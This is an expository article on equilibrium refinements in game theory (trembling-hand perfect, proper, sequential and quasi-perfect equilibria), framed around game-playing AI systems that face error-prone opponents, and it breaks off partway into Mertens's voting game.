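# Equilibrium concepts for AI systems when players make mistakes

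## Games, equilibrium and moves that were not supposed to happen

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each player's result also depends on what the others do. Its central idea is the equilibrium, a set of plans, one for each player, such that no player has a reason to change their plan while the others keep to theirs. The standard version is Nash equilibrium, which the mathematician John Nash introduced in 1950. It assumes that everyone follows their plan, so it hardly restricts what a player should do after someone makes a move outside the plans. From the 1960s onwards, game theorists proposed stricter concepts, called refinements of Nash equilibrium, to fill this gap.

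The gap matters in practice for AI systems. Poker programs, for instance, often play a precomputed equilibrium strategy against opponents who make mistakes. In *Equilibrium Refinement for the Age of Machines*, Farina and Sandholm (2021) mention recreational games, military applications and business applications as settings where a machine that does not make mistakes faces players who do.

### Players, strategies and game trees

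A game consists of players, the strategies open to each of them, and payoffs, which measure how good each outcome is for each player. Players may randomise, and they then evaluate strategies by expected payoff. A strategy is a best response to the other players' strategies if no alternative yields a higher expected payoff against them. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the others. For two players with payoff functions u₁ and u₂, the pair (x, y) is an equilibrium when u₁(x, y) ≥ u₁(x′, y) for every alternative x′, and u₂(x, y) ≥ u₂(x, y′) for every alternative y′. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium.

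*Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) gives the usual argument for this condition, which is that a theory of how to play would defeat itself if someone who knew it had an incentive to ignore its advice. Good advice must therefore be a Nash equilibrium. This does not make every Nash equilibrium good advice, and one warning sign is weak dominance. A strategy is weakly dominated if some other strategy never does worse, whatever the opponents do, and sometimes does better. A strategy that is not weakly dominated is called admissible. A player gains nothing by choosing a weakly dominated strategy, but a Nash equilibrium can contain one because the definition compares payoffs only against the opponents' actual strategies.

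Many games unfold over time, and game theorists draw these as trees. Each branching point is a position at which one player, or chance, has to move; each branch is an action; each end point carries the payoffs. In poker the player to move does not know the exact position, since the opponent's cards are hidden. An information set is a group of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart, so that the player has to behave in the same way at all of them. A behaviour strategy assigns to each of a player's information sets a probability for every action available there. (The theory mostly assumes perfect recall as well: no player forgets what they once knew or did.)

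A behaviour strategy covers all of a player's information sets, including those that the game never reaches if everyone follows the equilibrium. These information sets are off the equilibrium path. Play reaches them only after a deviation, which is any move that departs, for whatever reason, from the strategy the other players expected.

### What an equilibrium strategy secures

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least its equilibrium payoff on average against any opponent. Suppose that (x, y) is an equilibrium that gives player 1 an expected payoff of v. Player 2's strategy y is a best response to x, and since player 2 gains only what player 1 loses, no other strategy can push player 1's expected payoff below v. Player 1 could therefore announce x in advance and still expect at least v, however well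 or badly player 2 plays. The number v is called the value of the game. The lecture notes *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) prove that all equilibria of such a game give the same payoffs, so it does not matter which one a player finds.

Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this guarantee. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) defines it as the amount that a best-responding adversary wins beyond the adversary's own value of the game. For a strategy x of player 1, this is v minus the minimum of u₁(x, y) over all y. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and player 1 wins a dollar if the coins match and loses a dollar if they do not. The value is 0, and the equilibrium strategy is to show each side half the time. If player 1 shows heads 60 per cent of the time, an opponent who always shows tails wins an average of 20 cents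 per round, so the exploitability of that strategy is 20 cents.

A strategy with zero exploitability can still fail to profit from an opponent's mistakes. Against an opponent who always shows heads, the half-and-half strategy earns nothing on average, whereas showing heads every time would earn a dollar a round. But a best response to a mistaken model of the opponent can itself be highly exploitable, as *StratFormer* (2026) points out. The player who always shows heads loses a dollar a round as soon as the opponent switches to tails.

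The guarantee does not carry over to general-sum games, in which one player's gain need not be the other's loss. The proof relied on y being both best for player 2 and worst for player 1, but in a general-sum game another strategy may hurt player 1 far more. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) illustrates the failure with the Battle of the Sexes, in which two people want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. Suppose meeting at the opera is worth 2 to the first and 1 to the second, meeting at the football is worth 1 to the first and 2 to the second, and missing each other is worth 0 to both. Both meetings are equilibria. If the first person goes to the opera and the second to the football, each has played an equilibrium strategy and each gets 0. The first person could have guaranteed an average of 2/3 by choosing the opera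 at random one time in three, so the equilibrium strategy was not the cautious one. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) calls this the equilibrium selection problem and adds that the outcome can be arbitrarily bad for both sides.

Adding players causes the same problem even when the payoffs sum to zero. Any two-player general-sum game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a dummy player whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two. *Securing Equal Share* (2024) therefore concludes that with more than two players, equilibrium strategies give no meaningful guarantee against opponents who are not playing an equilibrium.

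### A slip in a small game

Even where the guarantee holds, it is only a lower bound. Farina and Sandholm show this with a zero-sum game of at most two moves. Black moves first and can play a, which ends the game with 1 for Black and −1 for White, or b, which gives White the move. White then chooses between l, which gives both players 0, and r, which gives Black −5 and White 5. Black should play a, since 1 is better than 0 or −5. White then never moves, so White's plan doesn't affect the payoffs, and both (a, l) and (a, r) are Nash equilibria.

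If Black plays b by mistake, White gets 0 with l and 5 with r. Exploitability does not distinguish the two strategies, since both guarantee White the game's value of −1 and so have an exploitability of zero. Yet if Black makes this mistake with probability ε, l earns White 5ε less per game on average than r, or 0.05 less when ε is one per cent. Weak dominance does distinguish them here, because r does as well as l against a and better against b.

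Farina (2024), in *Sequential irrationality and perfect equilibria*, a lecture at MIT, makes the same point with a game in which Player 1 may quit at once or offer Player 2 $1,000 for guessing correctly whether the top card of a shuffled deck is the ace of spades. Player 1 can only lose money by making the offer, so in equilibrium Player 1 quits, and any guess by Player 2 is compatible with equilibrium. A bot's precomputed strategy could therefore be to guess "ace of spades". If an opponent makes the offer by mistake, that bot earns less than $20 on average, while one that guesses the opposite earns more than $980.

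Eliminating weakly dominated strategies is not enough to rule out bad play. Farina shows this by adding a move to the game that lets Player 1 hand over the $1,000 even after a wrong guess. The silly guess is then no longer weakly dominated, because Player 1 might make this gift only to people who guessed "ace of spades". But no sensible Player 1 would make the gift, so the guess is as poor as before. It is sequentially irrational, meaning that it prescribes, at some point in the tree, an action that is not optimal for the rest of the game.

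### When positions are hidden

The economist Reinhard Selten had proposed a remedy in 1965, the subgame perfect equilibrium. This is a combination of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium in the whole game and in every subgame. A subgame is a part of the tree that begins at a position alone in its information set and contains everything that can follow. No information set can include positions both inside and outside the subgame. In the small game above, the subgame after b consists of a single decision by White. Its only equilibrium is r, so (a, r) is subgame perfect and (a, l) is not.

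The remedy fails when White cannot see exactly what Black has done. In Farina and Sandholm's next example, Black has a third action, c, and when White has to move, White does not know whether Black played b or c. The payoffs are listed below, with Black's first.

| Black's action | White plays l | White plays r |
|---|---|---|
| a (the game ends) | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| b | 0, 0 | −5, 5 |
| c | −1, 1 | −5, 5 |

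Black's best action against l is still a, so (a, l) is again a Nash equilibrium. White would do better with r, by 5 after b and by 4 after c. But neither of White's two positions is alone in its information set, so neither begins a subgame. The only subgame is the whole game, so every Nash equilibrium, including (a, l), is subgame perfect. Games with hidden information generally have few subgames, so the condition excludes little in them. Selten acknowledged this problem in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), where he named his old condition "subgame perfect" and introduced a stricter one, trembling-hand perfection.

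Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, instead made players' beliefs part of the equilibrium. To compare l with r, White generally needs a belief about whether b or c has happened. A sequential equilibrium consists of strategies together with beliefs, which give the probability of every position in each information set. The strategies must be sequentially rational, meaning that at every information set the rest of the player's strategy is optimal given the beliefs and the other players' strategies. The beliefs must also be consistent with the strategies. On the equilibrium path, they must be the conditional probabilities given by Bayes' rule. Off the path, the rule gives zero divided by zero. Kreps and Wilson therefore take a sequence of strategies in which every action has positive probability, compute the beliefs for each member of the sequence, and require the equilibrium's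 strategies and beliefs to be the limits of these strategies and beliefs.

In the game with three actions, let Black play b with probability ε and c with probability ε². Given that White has to move, the probability of b is ε/(ε + ε²), or 1/(1 + ε), which tends to 1 as ε shrinks. If the two probabilities are swapped, it tends to 0, and other sequences can give any limit in between. The limit does not affect White's choice in this game. If White assigns probability μ to b, then l yields 1 − μ and r yields 5, so no sequential equilibrium contains l.

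With a small change to the payoffs, White's best reply depends on White's belief. Suppose r after c gives both players 0. Black still does best with a against either reply. For White, l yields 1 − μ as before and r now yields 5μ, so r is better only if μ is above 1/6. Both (a, l) and (a, r) are then sequential equilibria, each with beliefs that support it, and the definition does not favour either set of beliefs. To choose between them, White needs some account of why Black left the expected path.

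### Why a player deviates

Black may have intended a and played b by accident. Such a slip carries no information about what Black will do next. Game theorists model it as a tremble, which happens with a small positive probability ε, the error rate. Black may instead systematically misjudge positions of this type, in which case White should expect the same mistake again. Or Black may have chosen b deliberately to gain something later in the game.

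An example that Selten published in 1978, and that van Damme discusses at length, shows how much depends on the diagnosis. A chain store faces a possible rival in each of a finite number of towns in turn. If the rival stays out, it gets 1 and the chain gets 3. If it enters, the chain can give way, which gives the rival 3 and the chain 1, or fight, which gives both 0. In the last town the chain does better by giving way, so the rival enters. Fighting in the second-to-last town therefore cannot deter the last rival, so the chain gives way there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town. In the subgame perfect equilibrium every rival enters and the chain always gives way.

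Suppose, however, that the chain has fought in the first ten towns. In the equilibrium, the eleventh rival still enters, as though the ten fights were unconnected accidents. Van Damme reports that even people who accept the logic tend not to believe this, and that they expect a chain to fight early to frighten off later rivals.

Some game theorists resist the assumption that a player who has just acted irrationally will be rational from now on. Ken Binmore objected that people depart from perfect rationality in systematic ways, which theorists ought to model. Philip Reny thought the assumption self-contradictory, because rationality cannot remain common knowledge once a player has openly made a dominated move. Robert Aumann disagreed, at least for games in which players can see every earlier move. Others changed the chain-store game by adding a tiny probability that the chain prefers to fight.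 Then even a chain that prefers not to fight will do so deliberately while many towns remain, and its rivals stay out.

Researchers treat deviations in four main ways. In trembling-hand perfection and related concepts such as quasi-perfect equilibrium, a deviation is a slip whose probability shrinks to zero. Statistical models keep the error rate positive, at a level that researchers can estimate from observed play. Theorists of forward induction take an unexpected move to be a deliberate signal and look for the plan that would explain it. Researchers who study faults and attacks leave the cause open and look for strategies that hold up when some players behave arbitrarily.

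## Mistakes as vanishing slips: trembling-hand perfect and proper equilibrium

A rational player sometimes has to respond to a move that no rational player would make. According to van Damme, Selten (1975) concluded that a theory of rational play cannot determine the response if it rules such moves out. Selten therefore assumed that even careful players have some small chance of making a mistake, and he treated full rationality as the limit as that chance goes to zero. On this view, a sound equilibrium should survive small slips. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996) put the underlying idea more strongly in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, arguing that one cannot think coherently about a game in which mistakes are impossible.

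Selten models mistakes without trying to explain them. At each information set, the player's reason fails with small probability, and an unspecified psychological mechanism then picks the action. This mechanism gives every action a positive probability, so the players' choices can no longer make any part of the game tree unreachable. A strategy that prescribes a bad move anywhere therefore lowers the player's expected payoff, even if only slightly.

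### The perturbed game and its limit

The definition is easiest to follow in the normal form of a game, where all players choose a complete strategy at the same time. For a small ε > 0, the perturbed game has the same payoffs as the original, but player i may only use mixed strategies xᵢ with xᵢ(a) ≥ ε for every strategy a. In a Nash equilibrium of the perturbed game, players give the minimum probability ε to every strategy that is not a best response to what the others do, including their slips. A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium of the original game is a limit of such equilibria as ε goes to zero. Selten also let the minimum differ between actions. *Trembling-Hand Perfection and Correlation in Sequential Games* (Marchesi and Gatti, 2021) writes the minimum for action a as η(a) > 0. An equilibrium is then perfect if it is the limit of equilibria for at least one sequence of perturbed games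 in which all these minimums go to zero.

The following game has two Nash equilibria, (Top, Left) and (Bottom, Right).

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

At (Bottom, Right) neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. But suppose the column player intends Right and slips to Left with probability ε. Top then earns ε × 1 + (1 − ε) × 0 = ε, and Bottom earns 0. Top is therefore strictly better for every positive ε, and by symmetry so is Left for the column player. The only equilibrium of the perturbed game gives probability 1 − ε to Top and to Left, so only (Top, Left) is perfect.

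Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues (2026) introduce the concept with a game of this kind in *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* and concede that the example is brittle. If (Bottom, Right) paid each player 0.01, Bottom would earn 0.01(1 − ε) against a column player who slips to Left with probability ε. That is more than Top's ε whenever ε is below about one per cent, so (Bottom, Right) would be perfect. Vanishing slips can decide between two strategies only when their payoffs would otherwise be tied.

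An equivalent test does not require solving any perturbed game. A profile is fully mixed if every strategy has positive probability. A profile x\* is perfect if some sequence of fully mixed profiles x¹, x², … converges to x\* and each player's strategy in x\* is a best response to every profile in the sequence. An equilibrium x\* always passes if it is fully mixed, as in matching pennies, because the sequence can repeat x\*. It also passes if each player's strategy is their only best response, because it remains so after any small enough change in the others' behaviour. The test matters for equilibria in which some player is indifferent between a strategy they use and one they do not.

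### Existence and weak dominance

Every finite game has a perfect equilibrium. Nash's existence theorem applies to each perturbed game, because the constraint only shrinks the set of mixed strategies a little. As ε goes to zero, the equilibria stay within a closed and bounded set, so some subsequence converges, and its limit is a perfect equilibrium. Selten proved existence for all finite game trees with perfect recall in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*.

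A perfect equilibrium of the normal form never contains a weakly dominated strategy, since the dominating strategy does strictly better against opponents who play every strategy with positive probability. With two players the converse also holds, so a Nash equilibrium without weakly dominated strategies is perfect. Let x and y be the equilibrium strategies of the two players. Because no other strategy weakly dominates x, it is a best response to some fully mixed strategy z of the opponent, and it is a best response to y because the two form an equilibrium. Expected payoffs are linear in the opponent's probabilities, so x is also a best response to the mixture (1 − ε)y + εz. These mixtures are fully mixed and converge to y as ε goes to zero, as the test requires. The same argument applies to y.

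The equivalence fails with three players. Suppose that Players 2 and 3 each have a task that they strictly prefer to carry out, while Player 1 chooses between two insurance policies. Policy A pays 1 if exactly one of the others fails, and policy B pays 1 if both fail. In equilibrium nobody fails, so both policies pay nothing and Player 1 may choose either. Policy B is not weakly dominated, because it pays more when both fail. But if each player fails independently with probability ε, A pays 2ε(1 − ε) on average and B pays ε². At a failure rate of one per cent, A pays 0.0198 and B pays 0.0001. A also pays more on average if the two players have different small failure rates, so no perfect equilibrium includes B. The two-player proof does not carry over because, when failures are rare, B is a best response only if the other players tend to fail together, and perfect equilibrium assumes that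 players make mistakes independently.

### Slips in plans and slips in moves

In a game tree, a player might slip in choosing a plan for the whole tree or in making a single move. A game with three decisions shows the difference. Player 1 can stop, which gives each player a payoff of 1, or continue. Player 2 can then take, which gives 0 to Player 1 and 1 to Player 2, or pass. If Player 2 passes, Player 1 chooses between G, which gives each player 2, and B, which gives each player 0.

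Player 1 should choose G at the end, so Player 2 should pass and Player 1 should continue. Yet the normal form also has an equilibrium in which Player 1 stops and Player 2 would take. It contains no weakly dominated strategy, so it is perfect. The slips that support it make the plan "continue, then B" far more likely than "continue, then G", so if Player 2 sees Player 1 continue, Player 2 expects B and takes. Etessami (2014), in *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium*, points out that a perfect equilibrium of the normal form need not even be subgame perfect.

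Selten instead modeled slips as mistakes at individual moves. His agent normal form assigns each information set to a separate agent, who has the original player's payoffs but chooses only the action there. An extensive-form perfect equilibrium (EFPE) is a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium of this agent form. In the perturbed tree, every action a at every information set has probability at least η(a), whatever happened earlier. Player 1's last agent therefore chooses B only with its minimum probability, say ε. Passing gives Player 2 an expected payoff of 2(1 − ε), more than the 1 from taking, so Player 2 passes and Player 1 continues. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) applies the same construction to games drawn as causal diagrams, with a minimum probability for each action in each situation that the decision-maker might observe.

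Without slips, the agent form has a Nash equilibrium in which Player 1's first agent stops, Player 2 plans to pass and Player 1's last agent plans B. The first agent prefers to stop given the last agent's plan, and the last agent has no reason to change that plan because it never moves. Player 1 as a single player would do better by changing both decisions at once. With slips, the last decision is reached with positive probability, so its agent strictly prefers G and this equilibrium disappears.

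Every EFPE, paired with suitable beliefs, is also a sequential equilibrium. Hillas and Kohlberg cite a result by Kreps and Wilson, and by Blume and Zame, that the two concepts select the same strategies in any given tree for all but a negligible set of payoffs. The exceptions involve ties, as in the two-by-two game, where (Bottom, Right) is a sequential equilibrium but not a perfect one. Because a player's later moves belong to other agents, players in an EFPE also guard against their own future slips. Blume and Meier (2019) note in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* that this can lead players to choose weakly dominated strategies.

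The selected equilibria also depend on how one draws the game tree. In an example like one that Hillas and Kohlberg discuss, Player 1 can take an outside option worth 3 or enter by playing M or N. If Player 1 enters, Player 2 replies with L or R without seeing whether Player 1 chose M or N.

| Player 1's move | Player 2 replies L | Player 2 replies R |
|---|---|---|
| M | 2, 0 | 4, 1 |
| N | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |

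If Player 1 chooses among all three options at once, there is an EFPE in which Player 1 takes the outside option. Slips to N may be more common than slips to M, in which case Player 2 should reply L, and entering earns Player 1 at most 2. Suppose instead that Player 1 first decides whether to enter and then chooses between M and N. M is better than N against either reply, so N becomes a rare second slip. Player 2 then replies R, and Player 1 enters to earn 4. Both trees have the same available outcomes, but only the second determines which slip is more common.

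### Proper equilibrium: costlier mistakes are rarer

Roger Myerson addressed this freedom in 1978. He illustrated the problem with a three-by-three game in which both players always receive the same payoff. The version below is the two-by-two game with an added strategy, Blunder, that neither player would choose deliberately. Each entry is the payoff each player receives.

| | Left | Right | Blunder |
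|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | −9 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | −7 |
| Blunder | −9 | −7 | −10 |

Suppose the column player intends Right but slips to Left and to Blunder with probability ε each. Top earns ε − 9ε = −8ε and Bottom earns −7ε, so Bottom is better and (Bottom, Right) is perfect. Without Blunder, small slips excluded this equilibrium, so adding a strategy that is strictly worse than the others has changed which equilibria are perfect.

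Myerson's remedy was to make worse mistakes less likely. A fully mixed profile σ is ε-proper if, for every player i, σᵢ(a) ≤ ε σᵢ(a′) whenever strategy a has a lower expected payoff than a′ against the other players' strategies in σ. A proper equilibrium is a limit of ε-proper profiles as ε goes to zero. Trembling-hand perfect equilibrium can be defined the same way, except that the only condition on the fully mixed profiles is that each strategy that is not a best response has probability at most ε. Properness adds a ranking of the inferior strategies to this condition, so every proper equilibrium is perfect.

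In the three-by-three game, Blunder is always worse for the column player than Left, so its probability is at most ε times p, the probability of Left. Top's advantage over Bottom is 1 when the column player chooses Left and −2 when the column player chooses Blunder. The expected advantage is therefore at least p − 2εp, which is positive once ε is below one half. The only proper equilibrium is (Top, Left). Properness also removes the outside-option equilibrium in the game with M and N. N gives Player 1 a lower payoff than M, so Player 2 should expect M and reply R, however one draws the game tree.

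Properness can also determine how a player should prepare for a mistake. In a variant of matching pennies, Player 1 hides a penny heads up or tails up. Player 2 can either grab the penny or guess which side is up and keep the penny if the guess is right. Player 1's payoff comes first in each pair.

| Player 2's action | Player 1 hides heads | Player 1 hides tails |
|---|---|---|
| Guess heads | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |
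| Guess tails | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Grab the penny | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |

In every Nash equilibrium Player 2 grabs the penny, and Player 1 may hide it in any way. All these equilibria are perfect. For example, always hiding the penny heads up is a best response if Player 2's slips are mostly guesses of tails. But that pattern of slips would be odd, because when the penny always lies heads up, guessing tails costs Player 2 a penny and guessing heads costs nothing.

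Suppose that in an ε-proper profile Player 1 hides heads more than half the time. Guessing tails is then a worse mistake than guessing heads, so Player 2 makes it at most ε times as often. Player 1 therefore does better to hide tails, and so must hide heads at most ε times as often as tails, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning rules out hiding tails more than half the time. In the only proper equilibrium, Player 1 hides each side half the time. This does as well as any other choice against a player who grabs the penny, and it saves the penny half the time against one who guesses.

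Anagnostides and colleagues describe how Kohlberg and Mertens obtained proper equilibria from perturbed games. A player with m strategies must choose a mixed strategy that is a weighted average of reorderings of the probabilities 1, ε, ε², …, εᵐ⁻¹, scaled to add up to one. The best strategy then receives a probability near one, the next best roughly ε, and so on. Since these sets of allowed mixed strategies are closed, bounded and convex, each perturbed game has an equilibrium, and a proper equilibrium always exists.

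Proper equilibrium makes a strong assumption about how mistakes are ranked. In the limit, a mistake that costs one cent is infinitely more likely than one that costs two cents, so even a player who slips must rank the payoffs correctly. This is plausible if players are more careful when more is at stake, but less plausible if they have misread the rules.

### Ranking mistakes at each decision

Myerson's definition ranks complete plans, but one can instead rank the actions at each information set separately, which applies properness to the agent form. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) studies this version, which goes back to van Damme and to Kohlberg and Mertens. For a behaviour profile b, let V_h(a; b) be the expected payoff of the player who moves at information set h if that player chooses a there and all other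 behaviour, including the player's own later moves, stays as in b. The profile is extensive-form ε-proper if it is fully mixed and V_h(a; b) < V_h(c; b) implies b_h(a) ≤ ε b_h(c), for all actions a and c at every information set h. An extensive-form proper equilibrium is a limit of such profiles as ε goes to zero, and it is always an extensive-form perfect equilibrium (EFPE).

The two versions of properness can select different equilibria even when only one player makes decisions. In Ganzfried's example, Player 1 can choose Out and receive 1, or choose In and then pick either G, worth 1, or B, worth 0. Player 2 has no moves and receives the negative of each payoff. If Player 1 later slips to B with probability q > 0, In earns an expected 1 − q, less than the 1 from Out. The extensive-form version ranks actions, so it counts In as a mistake, and its only proper equilibrium is to choose Out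 and plan G in case of a slip to In.

Ranking plans gives a different result. The plan "In, then G" and both plans that begin with Out earn 1, while "In, then B" earns less. If "In, then G" has weight 1, each Out plan has weight η, and "In, then B" has weight η², then scaling the weights to add up to one gives an η-proper mixed strategy. This strategy converges to "In, then G" as η goes to zero, so that plan is a proper equilibrium of the normal form. Whether Player 1 should avoid In therefore depends on whether the theory includes the risk of Player 1's own later slip.

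### One sequence of slips or all of them

Trembling-hand perfection requires only that some sequence of slips supports the equilibrium, so a critic can object that a suitable sequence may be easy to invent. One example is the game in which White cannot tell whether Black has played b or c, in the version where r after c pays both players 0. There, r is White's better reply exactly when b is more than one fifth as likely as c. Both (a, l) and (a, r) are therefore perfect, supported by different ratios of slips.

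In 1981 Akira Okada proposed a stricter concept. A strictly perfect equilibrium must be a limit of equilibria for every sequence of perturbed games whose minimum probabilities go to zero. Equilibria in which each player's strategy is the only best response to the others' strategies satisfy this, and so do fully mixed ones. Topolyan's *Essays on equilibrium refinements* gives another sufficient condition in terms of the game's payoffs and strategies.

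But some games, including the one between Black and White, have no strictly perfect equilibrium. Black plays a in every Nash equilibrium, because a earns 1 and nothing else earns more than 0. White's only best reply in the perturbed games is l if the minimum probability of c is always ten times that of b, but r if the two minimums are equal. No strategy for White is therefore the limit in both cases.

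This supports the weaker requirement to some extent. A theory meant to advise players in every game cannot use a condition that some games fail to satisfy, whereas no pattern of independent slips can justify an equilibrium that fails Selten's test. Kohlberg and Mertens instead looked for a set of equilibria that together cover every perturbation. In this game, (a, l) and (a, r) would form such a set, but White would still have no advice on how to reply.

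Properness does determine White's reply, because it requires worse mistakes to be less likely. If White always replies l, c is Black's worse mistake, so White should expect b and switch to r. If White always replies r, b is the worse mistake, so White should switch back to l. In the only proper equilibrium, White plays l with probability 5/6 and r with probability 1/6. Black then loses 5/6 on average after either slip, and White gains 5/6 whichever slip is more common.

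### Are slips independent?

The definitions also assume that slips are independent. If Players 2 and 3 fail with probabilities ε₂ and ε₃, both fail with probability ε₂ε₃, which is why policy B looked worthless in the insurance example. Suppose that a shared fault makes both players fail one per cent of the time, and that each also fails separately 0.1 per cent of the time. Policy A then pays about 0.002 on average and policy B about 0.01, so policy B is the better choice even though the definition excludes it.

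A player can treat one opponent's slip as evidence that another will slip, even if the slips have no common cause. Hillas and Kohlberg argue that a player who is unsure how people behave in a given situation can learn about one opponent from another, even if the opponents act independently. The same reasoning applies to error rates. Suppose Player 1 believes that both opponents slip at the same rate, which is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent. Before seeing either opponent act, Player 1 expects each to slip with a probability of about 5 per cent. After seeing one slip, Player 1 is almost certain that the rate is 10 per cent, so the probability that the other slips rises to about 9.9 per cent.

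EFPE differs from perfection in the normal form by assuming that a single player's mistakes at different moves are independent. In the game with three decisions, Player 2 passes because Player 1's first slip does not make a second one more likely. If it did, taking could be the sensible response. The chain-store game raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Even Marchesi and Gatti, who study games in which a mediator coordinates players through private recommendations, assume that players following those recommendations make mistakes independently at each information set.

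A defender of Selten can reply that errors with a common cause belong in the description of the game. The modeller can add a chance move that decides whether a shared fault occurs, or whether the chain likes to fight, and treat only the remaining errors as independent slips. This works if the modeller knows which common causes to include. A modeller who leaves them open can rule out fewer equilibria. Hillas and Kohlberg, summarising results by Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine and by Reny, report that if a deviation may mean that the deviating player's payoffs are not as described, every perfect equilibrium of the normal form can be self-enforcing, including the one in which Player 1 stops because Player 2 would take. If the deviation may mean that the other players' payoffs are different too, every Nash equilibrium can be self-enforcing.

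## Allowing for others' mistakes but not one's own: quasi-perfect equilibrium

In an extensive-form perfect equilibrium (EFPE), players guard against their own later mistakes as well as everyone else's. Theorists who model deviations as trembles disagree about whether players should guard against their own. Suppose that Player 1 can make a simple decision or hand it to Player 2. Whoever decides can choose a good option, which gives each player 1, or a bad one, which gives each player 0. Van Damme published this game in 1984. In *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium*, Pimienta and Shen (2010) call it a standard example of how EFPE can select an unreasonable equilibrium.

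If Player 1 slips to the bad option with probability ε₁ and Player 2 does so with probability ε₂, then Player 1 earns an average of 1 − ε₁ by keeping the decision and 1 − ε₂ by handing it over. When Player 2 slips less often, Player 1 should hand the decision over, so there is an EFPE in which this happens. Yet handing it over is weakly dominated, because Player 1 can get 1 for certain by keeping the decision and choosing well, whereas Player 2 might choose badly.

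Van Damme proposed quasi-perfect equilibrium (QPE) in the same 1984 paper. In a QPE, players allow for the mistakes of others, both past and future, but assume they will make none themselves in the future, even if they have already made one. Player 1 then compares 1 with 1 − ε₂ and keeps the decision.

### The definition

Let b be a fully mixed behaviour profile, and let h be an information set of player i. Let W_h(c; b) be the highest expected payoff that player i can get from h onwards after choosing action c at h, while the others play as in b. Player i's strategy is an ε-quasi-perfect best response if, at each of player i's information sets, W_h(c; b) < W_h(d; b) implies that the probability b_h(c) of playing c is at most ε. The profile is ε-quasi-perfect if this holds for every player, and a quasi-perfect equilibrium (QPE) is a limit of such profiles as ε goes to zero.

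The definition of extensive-form proper equilibrium used a similar quantity, V_h(c; b), in which the player's own later moves stay as they are in b, including any slips. Replacing W_h above with V_h gives EFPE. Quasi-perfect equilibrium and EFPE therefore differ only in whether players expect to carry out the rest of their own plans without mistakes.

Every QPE is both a sequential equilibrium and a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium of the normal form, so its strategies are optimal at every information set and never weakly dominated. Van Damme used proper equilibria of the normal form to prove that a QPE always exists. Etessami later proved this directly for any number of players, using Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

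### Minimum probabilities for sequences of moves

Miltersen and Sørensen (2007), in *Computing a quasi-perfect equilibrium of a two-player game*, showed how to obtain QPEs from perturbed games. Selten's perturbed tree gives every action a minimum probability. Miltersen and Sørensen instead give every sequence of a player's own actions a minimum probability, which is εᵏ for a sequence of k actions. The probability of a sequence is the product of the player's probabilities of choosing each action in it, excluding the probabilities of chance moves and other players' actions.

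In the one-player game with Out and In, Out pays 1, and In leads to a choice between G, worth 1, and B, worth 0. The player's expected payoff is 1 minus the probability of the sequence "In, then B". With Selten's slips, this probability is at least ε times the probability of In, so the player avoids In as far as possible. With Miltersen and Sørensen's bound, it is at least ε², however often the player chooses In. The player can therefore choose In with any probability from ε to 1 − ε without lowering the expected payoff, like someone who does not expect to slip later.

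Their proof that the limits are QPEs relies on slack in the bounds. Every sequence that leads to an information set h has at least its minimum probability, say εᵏ. If the player then chooses an action with probability greater than ε, the longer sequence has a probability above its own minimum, εᵏ⁺¹. The same is true of each further action chosen with probability greater than ε. The player could therefore shift some probability from this continuation to a better one if one existed, so in an equilibrium of the perturbed game, this continuation must already be optimal.

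To get advice for positions off the equilibrium path, one has to compute each action's probability at its information set before letting ε go to zero, because the sequence probabilities there all vanish in the limit and computing it afterwards would mean dividing zero by zero. The limits include only some of the QPEs, but Farina and Sandholm cite a later result by Gatti, Gilli and Marchesi that a wider choice of polynomials in ε yields all of them.

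Farina and Sandholm show that a seemingly simpler rule, giving every sequence the same minimum probability ε, can produce bad advice even though it also makes every part of the tree reachable. In their zero-sum example, Player 1 can play a, which ends the game with 2 for Player 1, or b. After b, Player 2 plays r or s. After r, Player 1 chooses between c, worth 1 to Player 1, and d, worth −2. After s, both of Player 1's options are worth 0. Player 1 should choose c over d, so Player 2 should answer b with s.

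With the uniform bound, "b, then c" and "b, then d" must each have probability at least ε, so b must have probability at least 2ε. Player 1 prefers a to anything that can follow b, so plays b with probability exactly 2ε. Each sequence then has probability exactly ε, which means Player 1 chooses c and d half the time each. Player 1 therefore averages −1/2 after r, which makes r better than s for Player 2. These choices remain in the limit, so the equilibrium is not even subgame perfect.

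Under Miltersen and Sørensen's bound, b has probability ε and "b, then d" has probability ε². So Player 1 chooses d after r with probability ε, r gives Player 1 an average of 1 − 3ε, and Player 2 correctly prefers s. *Quasi-Perfect Stackelberg Equilibrium* (Marchesi, Farina and colleagues, 2018) gives a general condition for games in which one player commits to a strategy first. The minimum probability of a sequence must approach zero faster than that of the shorter sequence it extends, so that a second mistake is much rarer than a first. The uniform bound violates this condition.

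### Mertens's voting game

The game in which Player 1 can hand over a decision also has a sensible EFPE, in which Player 1 keeps it. *Two examples of strategic equilibrium* (Mertens, 1995) presents a game with no sensible EFPE. Two players vote in secret on which of them will perform an effortless task. Both get 1 if the task goes well and 0 if it goes badly. If both vote for the same player, that player performs it. If each votes for themselves, a random draw decides, and the chosen player does not learn that there was a draw. If each votes for the other, an outsider who never makes mistakes performs it.

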